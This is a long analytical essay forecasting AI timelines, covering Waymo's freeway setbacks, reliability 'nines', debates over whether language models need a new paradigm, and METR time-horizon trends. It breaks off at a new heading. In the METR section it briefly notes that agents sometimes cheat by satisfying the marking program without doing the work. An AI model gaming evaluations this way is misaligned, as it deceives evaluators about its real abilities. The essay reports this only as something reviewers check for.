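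Waymo's freeway service has gone worse. The company had opened freeways to passengers in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). In May 2026 it paused freeway rides and issued a recall because its cars had trouble with construction zones. It told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. It resumed the rides later in the year, but on 5 November three of its cars entered an active closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

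California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has given no date for a decision. Late in November, Waymo issued two further recalls on one day, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

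### What held the cars back

Regulation explains little of the delay in driverless cars before 2020. Companies were already testing cars on California's public roads by 2014, so they could look for faults and fix them, but Waymo needed six more years to open in one city. One participant in the 2024 discussion thought that Waymo had essentially solved driving between 2021 and 2024, and that liability and regulation were the main reasons so few driverless cars were on the road.

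The delay from the freeway ban seems more technical than regulatory. The regulator was responding to a fault that Waymo had already tried to fix once, and the company also stopped freeway driving in states where California has no authority.

Liability probably matters less directly, because it affects how reliable a car must be before a company will risk releasing it. People tolerate many crashes by human drivers. If they tolerated as many by self-driving cars, companies could have launched earlier and in more places.

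Karpathy blames rare situations, and the freeway incidents fit that explanation well. A patrol car weaving across the lanes to hold back traffic is unusual, but most human drivers would understand it the first time they saw it. There are a great many such cases, and engineers may have to find each one, collect examples and correct the car's behaviour. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, which helps them avoid some of the strangest cases.

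Cost helps to explain why driverless taxis spread slowly after 2020, but not why there was no service before then. In October 2025 Karpathy said that they were still uneconomical. He suspected that more people were supervising them remotely than passengers realised, though he admitted knowing nothing specific about Waymo. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports California data showing that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state carried no passenger in the third quarter of 2026.

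Some of these causes would delay AI agents much less. Patel pointed out to Karpathy that developers of self-driving cars spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models already have to some degree. Moving an agent into a new profession might then be like taking a working car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. He added that a car has to react almost instantly, which limits the size of its model, and that each extra car costs far more than another session with a language model. Karpathy largely accepted the points about speed and cost. He was less sure about common sense, because models still had many gaps and he didn't think they generalised as well as Patel's comparison assumed.

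### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the work between a demonstration and a product a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, at 99% it has two, and at 99.9% it has three. A good demonstration needs only the first. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he told Patel, and he thought his team at Tesla had got through two or three of them in about five years. That is one nine every 20 to 30 months. If he is right, the remaining delay is easy to write down:

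delay = (nines required − nines achieved) × time per nine

His claim is an impression from experience, and there is a reason to expect each step to take more work than the last. The failures that separate 99% from 99.9% are ten times rarer than those that separate 90% from 99%, so a team has to watch about ten times as many attempts to find them. The work can stay constant only if the number of attempts grows as fast as the failures become rare. Waymo's 25-fold growth in rides over two years would have been enough for that. AI companies also have plenty of attempts, but they learn about a failure only if somebody notices it.

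Waymo's record gives an idea of how many nines of reliability a deployed system reaches. From 2021 to 2024, its cars had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Both complete more than 99.999% of miles without such a crash, which is between five and six nines, and Waymo is ahead by half a nine. The number of nines would be lower if we counted per ride instead of per mile. The crash rate also leaves out failures that don't end in a reportable crash, such as driving into a closed work zone without hitting anything.

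Karpathy's estimate that agents able to replace an employee are a decade away rests partly on this experience. He averaged his impressions from about 15 years in AI rather than counting nines of reliability, and said "it just feels like a decade to me". Willison agreed that nobody would build such an agent in 2025, but said coding agents that run tools in a loop were already very good.

We can get a rough idea of how fast those coding agents are collecting nines. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go wrong at any moment of a task. The length of task it completes half the time is then inversely proportional to its error rate:

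50% time horizon = 0.69 / errors per hour

The 50% horizon grew about sixfold in the half-year after August 2025, so the error rate must have fallen by about the same factor. Adding a nine of reliability means cutting the error rate tenfold, which would take just under eight months at that pace. That is about three times as fast as Tesla's progress. The comparison is crude because that half-year was unusually quick, the tasks all involved software, and real errors cluster in the hard parts of a job.

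The same assumption shows how far a time horizon is from dependable work. In early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks about half the time. At a 99% success rate, its horizon would have been only about ten minutes. To complete 12-hour tasks 99% of the time, an agent like this would need an error rate about 69 times lower, which is a little under two nines. The table gives the time needed to get from success on half of attempts to various stricter standards:

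| Success rate required | At Tesla's pace (20–30 months per nine) | At the pace of coding agents (about 8 months per nine) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 to 4.5 years | 14 months |
| 99.9% | 5 to 7 years | 22 months |
| 99.99% | 6.5 to 9.5 years | 30 months |

Karpathy's estimate of a decade is close to what I would expect from his experience at Tesla for work that needs 99.99% reliability, but it looks too long for software.

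### How much can agents gain by correcting their errors?

Herd had replied in advance to arguments of this kind when he pointed out that people get through long tasks by catching and fixing their mistakes. If *e* is the chance of an error at each step and *c* is the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs, then

chance of completing *n* steps = (1 − *e* × (1 − *c*))ⁿ

If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps, repairing nine in ten of them raises its chance of completing a 100-step task from 37% to about 90%, the same as if it made only one error per thousand steps. Checking that repairs this many errors therefore adds a nine of reliability, which took Karpathy's team around two years. Repairing 99 errors in 100 would add two nines and raise the chance to 99%. A programmer can get some of this benefit in an afternoon by writing tests, so Herd's reply is strong wherever checking takes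 little effort.

It is weaker when the agent can't detect its own mistakes. An agent that has misread a client's instructions will probably check its work against the same misreading and find nothing wrong. If one error in ten is like this, *c* can't exceed 0.9, and extra checks won't raise the success rate on the 100-step task above 90%. A 1,000-step task would be back to a 37% success rate. The agents in Continual Learning Bench seem to have this weakness, since they often kept wrong beliefs despite feedback.

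The agent must also still be able to undo the error. Drivers correct errors all the time, for example by steering back without thinking when they drift towards the kerb. A crash happens when there is no time left to correct. People do need many nines of reliability for this sort of work, and the crash figures show that they have them.

### Which work resembles driving?

Errors seem much easier to undo in coding than in driving. An agent can run the program, see that it fails, go back to an earlier version and try again, and most errors waste only a few minutes of computing.

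Karpathy disagrees about software that many people depend on. A single mistake in it can leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, which he considers potentially worse than a car crash. Patel added that AI writes code so quickly that even very rare mistakes would happen often. He estimated that a human driver makes one mistake every seven years. A company running 1,000 agents, each working at a person's pace and making serious mistakes equally rarely, would have a serious mistake every two and a half days.

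They are right about the danger, but a company can test an agent's code, have other people or models review it, and try it on a few users before releasing it to everyone. Most office work is similar. An accountant can correct a tax return until someone submits it, and a lawyer can correct a contract until someone signs it. Unlike driving, where a mistake at any second may be irreversible, these jobs have only a few irreversible steps, and everyone knows where they are. An employer can have a person approve those steps and let an agent do the rest.

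This arrangement brings most of the benefit early, but it keeps a person in the job. Karpathy made the same complaint about the remote operators of driverless taxis. In his view, the companies have moved the human driver out of sight without quite removing the need for one. The arrangement would therefore delay full automation more than it would delay large economic effects.

Some other jobs are like driving in that mistakes must be avoided in the moment. An air traffic controller or an emergency dispatcher has to be right within seconds, and a negotiator can't take back an offer that the other side has heard. Sotala's example of running a startup poses a different problem. The company may take years to succeed or fail, so nobody can practise this a million times, and even then nobody can be sure which decisions mattered or how much was luck. Human founders manage because they bring skills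 from other work, as Sotala acknowledged. The delay here therefore depends mostly on how well AI's skills transfer, and neither column of the table is a good guide to it.

For work that resembles coding, getting from a convincing demonstration to dependable use probably takes one to two years, which matches the gap between chain-of-thought prompting and o1. Much of that time has already passed for software, so reliability should add little to forecasts for the Automated Coder. For work that resembles driving, three to seven years is more plausible. The 13 years from the DARPA competition to the service in Phoenix are better treated as a bad case, because language models start with much of the perception and common sense that the early cars lacked.

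AGI by LEAP's definition probably won't arrive until AI is reliable at some of the slower work. The definition lets an AI fall short on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. That allowance covers the occasional irreversible decision in an office job, but not failure at air traffic control, where such decisions are most of the job.

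## If AI needs a new paradigm, how long would one take?

Better memory and fewer errors will lead to AGI only if large language models are the right thing to improve. Some researchers think they aren't, and that AGI needs a new paradigm, meaning a different basic approach to building AI. Finding one could cause the longest delay, and the hardest to estimate, because nobody can predict when someone will have the right idea.

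### Why language models might not be enough

The most common complaint about language models is that they imitate. Richard Sutton argues that they learn to reproduce what people wrote, while an animal learns from what happens when it acts. RDCO's *Richard Sutton on Dwarkesh Patel* (2026), a company's notes on an interview with Sutton, argues that most AI agents on sale in 2026 don't learn from the results of their actions either. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, objects that text contains too little information about the physical world. He thinks AI should learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data, then use that knowledge to plan.

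Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safe, gave the most detailed version in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025). He argues that imitation quickly gives language models impressive abilities but limits them to what people already know. He expects they will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. His evidence that some other algorithm could do it is the human cortex, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system that starts out nearly blank. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, and Byrnes doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would do the same.

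Thane Ruthenis and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worry more about originality. In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Ruthenis argued that language models can solve problems whose solutions are in their training data, as well as very similar problems. A model could therefore succeed at one task and fail at another that any person would find equally easy. He expected models up to and including GPT-6 to bring only subtle improvements.

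In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (July 2025), Benson-Tilsen distinguishes between copying an idea and arriving at it oneself. He argues that a child mostly works out what a chair is before learning the word, whereas a language model gets both the concept and the word from people. He thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search, and that people have found only a few of them. As evidence that language models lack the rest, he says that they need far more data than people do, and that a person who knew everything they know would do far more with it.

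These critics give very different dates:

| Who | When | What they expect | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen | 2023 | AGI | 3–10% within 10 to 15 years; median about 2075 |
| Ruthenis | March 2025 | The remaining insights | 5 to 15 years, so 2030 to 2040 |
| Byrnes | June 2025 | The next paradigm, then superintelligence | "Probably" 5 to 25 years, so 2030 to 2050 |
| LeCun | 2025 or earlier | Human-level AI | At least a decade, probably much more |
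| Sutton | 2025 or earlier | Understanding intelligence | 25% by 2030 |

They also disagree about what should replace language models. LeCun wants AI to learn a model of the physical world, Sutton wants agents that learn continuously by trial and error, and Byrnes expects something like the algorithm in the cortex. Even if all three are right that language models fall short, at most one or two of them can be right about the remedy. That is a reason to distrust the earlier dates, which assume that someone's preferred approach works.

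Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen's opponent in the 2025 debate, gave about even odds of runaway self-improving AI by 2029. He accepted that a model trained only on human text is limited to what people can write. But training on people's ratings of a model's answers raises that limit to what people can recognise as good, which is higher than what they can produce. Training on answers checked by a computer raises it again, because the model can find correct solutions that no person has thought of. Byrnes kept to his position in his 2026 post *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. One reader replied that models get most of their basic concepts from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning then reshapes these to an extent nobody can measure yet.

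Demski also thought that models might be able to learn from less data. In a contest called the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train models on about as much language as a child hears. By changing the design slightly and repeating the data, they reached roughly the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. GPT-2 is much weaker than today's models, but the result suggests that models use data inefficiently partly because developers have had plenty of text and no reason to economise.

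### The chicken-and-egg worry

In the December 2024 discussion, Byrnes questioned the argument that a missing paradigm might not matter much because AI will soon speed up AI research and could invent it. He distinguished routine research, such as running experiments and making code faster, from inventing new concepts. AI might soon automate the routine work without helping much with new concepts. If building AI that can invent concepts itself requires a new concept, people will have to find that concept with little speedup from AI.

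Byrnes's example was belief propagation, a method for working out probabilities when many uncertain facts depend on one another. It repeatedly updates the probability of each fact using information passed from directly related facts. Byrnes said that Judea Pearl came up with it in 1982, although it could have run on a 1960s mainframe and social scientists had long had data to use it on. More computing power and tireless research assistants would therefore not have produced it sooner.

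Radford Neal, a statistician, replied that somebody had produced it sooner. Robert Gallager published the method in 1962 for correcting errors in transmitted messages. Neal had recognised in 1996 that the two methods were the same.

Another participant explained that Gallager accepted approximate answers but didn't notice that his method worked on probability problems in general. Pearl saw the general problem but wanted exact answers, so he limited himself to tree-shaped networks. The breakthrough combined the two approaches to give approximate answers to many kinds of problems. An AI that had read every paper could have told Pearl about Gallager's paper.

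With this correction, Byrnes's example partly supports the other side. For twenty years, Pearl lacked a paper published in another field's journal, and language models are very good at finding such papers. But Gallager still had to invent the method, and the example doesn't show whether an AI could have done that.

Several participants also doubted that a sharp line separates routine research from invention. One pointed out that earlier game-playing programs had already used all the main parts that developers combined in AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Byrnes agreed that he was describing a spectrum, but he worried that AI would become steadily less useful as research became more inventive.

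### What the mathematics of 2026 says about invention

Two years later, the evidence is much better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, much as a reader of Gallager might have helped Pearl. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". At that point Byrnes's distinction still looked sound.

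On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results. The best known is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns long lists of equations that each fix the difference between two unknown whole numbers in clock arithmetic. The conjecture states that even when some choice of numbers satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard. This means no efficient method can do it in general unless a huge class of famously hard problems is easy too.

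Experts had been working on the Unique Games conjecture for years. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat the Machines* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a milestone of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), her husband Scott Aaronson published texts she wrote on her first night with the proof. She said it "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing an answer with so much redundancy that someone can test it by reading only a few places. She also found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

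Moshkovitz then spent weeks on the proof with other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who made the conjecture. She still called the innovation a new code in the abstract of a talk that Aaronson posted on 30 October, but she now described it as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is an old tool. Earlier attempts that used it, or another standard tool called the long code, had got stuck at known points, and she explained in the talk how the new code gets around the limitations of both. So the AI seems to have invented a new part for a kind of proof that people already understood. That is less alien than her texts suggested, but it is hard to explain as retrieval from the training data.

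Other results support this. Aaronson says that OpenAI's faster algorithm for multiplying matrices, from the same release, uses a completely different approach from previous ones. Quanta Magazine reports that AI found a mathematical object that could not exist according to an influential 1996 paper. Believing that something is impossible can keep a whole field from looking for it, and AI researchers may be overlooking unfashionable ideas in the same way.

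To his credit, Ruthenis said in advance what would change his mind. He expected that longer reasoning would not lead to mathematics "being solved", but wrote that if it did, this "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". Mathematics isn't solved, but his claim that models can only handle problems that closely resemble their training data is now very hard to defend.

The outcome is more mixed for Byrnes. He answered the objection that a company would already have found a much better paradigm if one existed by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproven despite a million-dollar prize. Seventeen months later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with Claude and published a formal proof of 17 million lines (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). Byrnes was right that very able people can fail for a long time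 to find a solution that exists. But he had also expected language models to remain research tools on a par with Google, and Claude's role in the proof counts against that.

None of this shows that AI can invent a new kind of AI. Aaronson describes the people whose work AI has overtaken as those who cared about "crisply-stated problems". A mathematical problem of this kind specifies exactly what to prove, and a program can check each attempt with very little compute. Nobody has yet defined what the next paradigm has to do. Researchers have to train a candidate to test it, and a method that works well in a small experiment may fail in a large one.

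In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026), a former mathematician, holds that the real product of mathematics is understanding. He recalls a theorem of his own that took only a few pages to prove once he had got the preliminaries right. On this view, AI has become excellent at proof, but the hardest stage comes before that. The argument applies only partly to AI research, because a learning algorithm is useful whether or not anybody understands it. Engineers have used deep learning for years without fully understanding it.

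Past advances in AI also had more measurable goals than the word "paradigm" suggests. Deep learning won over the field in 2012 by doing far better than its rivals in an image-recognition contest. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and reported its scores on translation tests. Somebody could now give an AI a similar goal, such as learning language from as few words as a child does. The chicken-and-egg worry is therefore weaker than it was in 2024, but people may still have to choose the right goals, and experiments are much slower than proof-checking.

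### How long until the next big idea?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the size of the missing step by asking how far back we would have to go to find the common ancestor of language models and AGI. If AGI will still use deep learning but not language models, the step is about as big as the transformer, which dates from 2017. If AGI can't use deep learning either, the step is about as big as deep learning itself, which he dates to 2010.

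He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Here, the thing that has lasted is the gap since the previous advance. Suppose that this gap began *t₀* years ago and that we are at a random point within it. There is then a one in four chance that we are in its last quarter, with at least three-quarters of it behind us. In general:

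chance of waiting longer than *t* years = *t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

To find the date with a 25% chance, set this to 75%, which gives *t* = *t₀*/3. That is three years for a step like the transformer and a little over five for one like deep learning. The same formula gives the other dates:

| Size of the missing step | Years since the last one | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the transformer | 9 | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
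| Like deep learning | 16 | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

Alexander concludes that even people who insist AI needs a new paradigm should take the next three to five years seriously. The table supports him, but it also shows an even chance of waiting at least nine years and a one-in-four chance of waiting 27 or more.

A rule that uses a single past date looks flimsy, so it is worth comparing with a different assumption. Suppose that advances as big as the transformer arrive at random, at a constant average rate of one every nine years. The chance of none in *t* years is then e^(−*t*/9), and similar formulas cover cases where AGI needs more than one:

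| Advances needed | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 28% | 67% | 6 years |
| Two | 4.5% | 30% | 15 years |
| Three | 0.5% | 10% | 24 years |

The two methods give similar chances of a single advance within three years (25% and 28%) and fairly similar chances within ten (53% and 67%). The number of advances needed affects the forecast far more than the choice of method. If AGI needs two, it is very unlikely to arrive within three years. Benson-Tilsen expects AGI to need a whole series of insights, some of which depend on earlier ones, and this explains most of the difference between his median of 2075 and Alexander's dates.

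The size of the missing step matters just as much. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. If AGI needs only another step like reasoning models, his rule gives even odds of that step within about two years. If it needs something as basic as the neural network, which dates from the 1950s, the chance doesn't reach 25% for more than 20 years. The rule converts an opinion about what is missing into a date, but it can't be used to determine which opinion is right.

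Both calculations also assume that the next big advance will be the one AGI needs, but it might instead be a better way to generate video. If only half of big advances were relevant to AGI, the relevant ones would arrive every 18 years on average, and the chance of one within three years would fall from 28% to about 15%.

Alexander considers the objection that the easy ideas have already been found. He answers that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which tends to keep the time between advances about constant, and that AI has grown unusually fast. He expects AIs that do research to speed up progress further, so he treats his figures as an upper bound on the wait. Benson-Tilsen doubts that adding researchers helps that much, because most of the new ones work on scaling and adjusting the same few methods, and because some ideas depend on earlier ones. Both may be right about different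 periods. Companies have little reason to risk money on a replacement while language models keep improving, and Alexander expects them to look seriously only when progress stalls. He thinks they would then need a few months to try the proposals they already have. That is plausible if one of those proposals is good, but Byrnes points out that researchers have not yet explained how the cortex learns, despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

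### From the invention to full use

The first transformer couldn't hold a conversation, and ChatGPT came out five years later. A similar lag after the next breakthrough would push back every date above by about five years. Alexander thinks the next lag would be much shorter, because companies spent most of those five years scaling up their training runs. The data centres now exist, so if somebody invented a better method in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could give it enormous computing power almost at once.

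This is persuasive about hardware, but researchers did more than scale up in those five years. They also had to work out how to train a text predictor to be a helpful assistant, which is one of the landmarks on Alexander's list. A new paradigm would probably need similar discoveries, and engineers would have to learn its faults from scratch.

Byrnes expects an even shorter lag. He thinks going from a seemingly irrelevant method to superintelligence would take zero to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. He says *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same step with language models. He also thinks one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system.

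Byrnes expects the new paradigm to look unimpressive for most of its development and then improve suddenly, because a system that doesn't imitate people has to work its way up from nothing. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself, needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and little more to go far beyond it. Byrnes adds that once researchers understand the brain's method in outline, they can take the details from about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

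A long comment under the essay disputes nearly all of this:

- Language models also have a simple core, which someone could explain in a 30-page guide, and they still took many years of research.
- People would build weaker versions of the new method first, and would combine them with language models to get useful results sooner.
- Programs took years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. The commenter estimates that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one in Go takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power.
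- The first working version might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain, so a company would run it on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone could run it on a graphics card.

These objections seem strong to me, and the history of AI fits them better than it fits Byrnes's account. But they apply mainly to a sudden jump. If a large cluster can make an inefficient early version useful, the new paradigm could have large effects sooner than Byrnes expects, even if superintelligence then takes longer.

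Byrnes's two years also can't simply replace the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, because those five years began when the transformer was published, while Byrnes starts counting only when the new method is about to do something impressive. He says most of the work comes before that point. Someone may already have published the key idea and be struggling to make it beat language models at anything.

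A lag of one to three years from a recognised invention to full use seems reasonable, since the computing power is ready but the engineering isn't. If AGI needs one advance as big as the transformer, the median date for that advance is between 2032 and 2035, so AGI would follow between about 2033 and 2038. If everything else is ready by 2029, that is a delay of four to nine years. If AGI needs two such advances, the delay would be 13 to 15 years by the constant-rate calculation.

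Those delays apply only if language models fall short, which the events of 2026 have made less likely. The critics' most testable claim, that these models could not produce anything really new, has failed in mathematics, where it was easiest to test. Their arguments about learning from little data and running a long project without help have held up better. Both abilities matter more for AGI than for the Automated Coder, which will probably need no new paradigm.

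## What dates do measured trends give?

If today's approach is enough for the Automated Coder, a simple way to estimate its date is to find a measure that has grown steadily, decide what value the milestone requires, and extend the trend to that value. Forecasters have done this mainly with METR's time horizon and with coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. Both give 2028 or 2029 on middling assumptions, but other defensible assumptions move the date by years.

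### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, who average about five years' experience, to finish the task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that reviewers also check suspicious runs for cheating, where an agent satisfies the marking program without doing the work.

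METR then fits a curve that relates success to task length:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / *H*)^k)

*H* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The exponent *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time at tasks a quarter as long as *H*. These success rates are averages over tasks that differ a lot. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

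The clearest recent measurements date from May 2026, when an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over three hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, this is because only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. METR's June estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on the scoring. Many of the task lengths are also guesses. METR (2026), which introduced the current task suite in January, had human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

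The doubling time is better established. Over the long run the horizon has doubled about every 196 days, or six and a half months, but growth has sped up. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. A few months later *METR Time Horizons* put growth at roughly tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It also forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets and can no longer grow so fast. Four months is a fair round number for the recent trend.

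Errors in the human times appear to have little effect on the projected dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled contractors, a possible bias that has not been tested.

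Doublings of the time horizon may also not all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI models have almost as little trouble with tasks that take a person 30 minutes as with tasks that take two minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular, so the problem affects comparisons with older models more than forecasts from today's level. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has a true scale the way temperature does. A trend that is straight on METR's chart could therefore curve on another chart that is just as good.

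### Which horizon would be enough?

Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to AGI, or even to the Automated Coder. METR's tasks are self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire with no background could do in two hours. An employee who knows the project may need much less time. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Real jobs are also messier than METR's tasks, and AI does worse on messy tasks.

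Estimates of the required horizon vary accordingly. Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of three working years for the Automated Coder until early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to cut this to one year. Lifland's figure at the end of 2025 was about 125 years. A physicist who commented on the group's work thought that one month might already be superhuman. The table extends the trend from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in May 2026 to three of these values, with 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year:

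| 80% horizon required | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 5.7 | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| One year | 9.3 | June 2029 | May 2031 |
| 125 years | 16.3 | October 2031 | February 2035 |

The dates run from 2028 to 2035, and about half of that spread comes from the choice of requirement. Lifland and colleagues concede that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

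The table also assumes a constant doubling time. In the discussion of its December 2025 forecast, the AI Futures Project argued that growth should eventually become faster than exponential, and pointed to a toy model. Suppose that a person's progress on a project after *t* hours is *h₀* + *ht*, and an AI's is *a₀* + *at*. The AI starts ahead because it knows so much, but it gains less from each further hour. The person catches up at

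*t* = (*a₀* − *h₀*) / (*h* − *a*)

and this crossing point is the AI's time horizon. If the AI starts 8 points ahead and the person gains 2 points an hour, an AI that gains 1 point an hour has a horizon of 8 hours. At 1.8 points an hour its horizon is 40 hours, and at 2 points the person never catches up. A modest improvement in the AI has made the horizon infinite.

The physicist didn't accept the straight lines. For both people and machines, performance usually rises with the logarithm of the time spent and then reaches a ceiling, so he expected the horizon to stay finite and keep doubling long after AI had passed human engineers. This dispute matters a great deal if the required horizon is 125 years, but little for the physicist's own requirement of one month, which gives 2028 without any acceleration.

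Figures from inside AI companies suggest that real work is much harder than METR's tasks. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their models do the companies' own research work, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these results with the horizons implied by benchmark scores. At 80% success, the implied horizon is 33 times the horizon on internal work for OpenAI's models and 41 times for Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would add a delay of only about 20 months, since it amounts to about five doublings. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. He puts the implied horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes.

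Naam reconstructed the 26.7-hour figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale; METR did not measure it. He also responds to the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth are impossible, even a perfect AI would miss an 80% standard. Still, the data cast doubt on any forecast that treats a benchmark horizon as a horizon for real research.

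### Benchmarks and gaps

In December 2024, Lifland had proposed a way to allow for such differences. He would first forecast when AI would reach the top score on a good benchmark, then list the gaps between that score and real usefulness, and estimate how long each would take to cross.

He chose RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, because it came closest to the work of an AI company. Past trends gave about an even chance that AI would max it out by the end of 2025. His endpoint was AI that made algorithms improve about five times as fast as they would without AI developed after 2024. He thought this would take almost complete automation of research engineering, plus the ability to choose experiments as well as a typical company researcher. To get from the benchmark to that endpoint, he thought AI would have to handle longer tasks, slower or vaguer feedback, and large bodies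 of existing code, and become much cheaper or faster than people. He also allowed for gaps nobody had thought of. He estimated how long these gaps would take to close at the pace of 2024, then adjusted for growth in computing power and for help from AI itself. He found it quite plausible that AI would reach his endpoint by the end of 2028, with AGI perhaps a year later.

Lifland said that the times for crossing the gaps were the most important part and that he had little data on them. The critic of benchmark-based forecasts challenged these estimates on the grounds that companies mainly improve what they can measure. If anyone found a good way to measure a gap, companies would work on it and the measure would become another benchmark. On this view, the list of gaps consists by definition of things that nobody measures well, so recent progress on benchmarks will make the remaining work look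 faster than it is.

The critic, a programmer, said in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win any coding contest between them but couldn't do the critic's job unaided for an hour. The model lacked something hard to name, perhaps "taste" or the ability to see what matters in a messy situation. The critic expected companies to discover in 2027 or 2028 that better benchmark scores had not brought this ability, and only then to start seriously trying to develop it.

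One reply was that companies may be right to leave judgment until later. If researchers have more good ideas than time to test them, faster coding speeds up the whole laboratory, which can then work on judgment. Kokotajlo, answering a similar claim about new paradigms, said that people had often declared something beyond language models and seen them do it a year or two later. He asked how anyone could measure the missing quality, and whether it had really failed to improve. Lifland allowed that benchmarks might be too far from AGI to be informative, and said that forecasters could then track a real-world measure such as revenue.

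In November 2026, METR tested part of this dispute by giving models much longer tasks than before, along with some that depend on judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The exponential trend continued on the tasks that a program can mark, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked the models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

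So the unmeasured abilities do lag, as the critic said they would, but the lag matters less for some of Lifland's gaps than for others. AI has become much better at long tasks and large codebases since he listed them. The critic's warning still holds for vague feedback, another of Lifland's gaps.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

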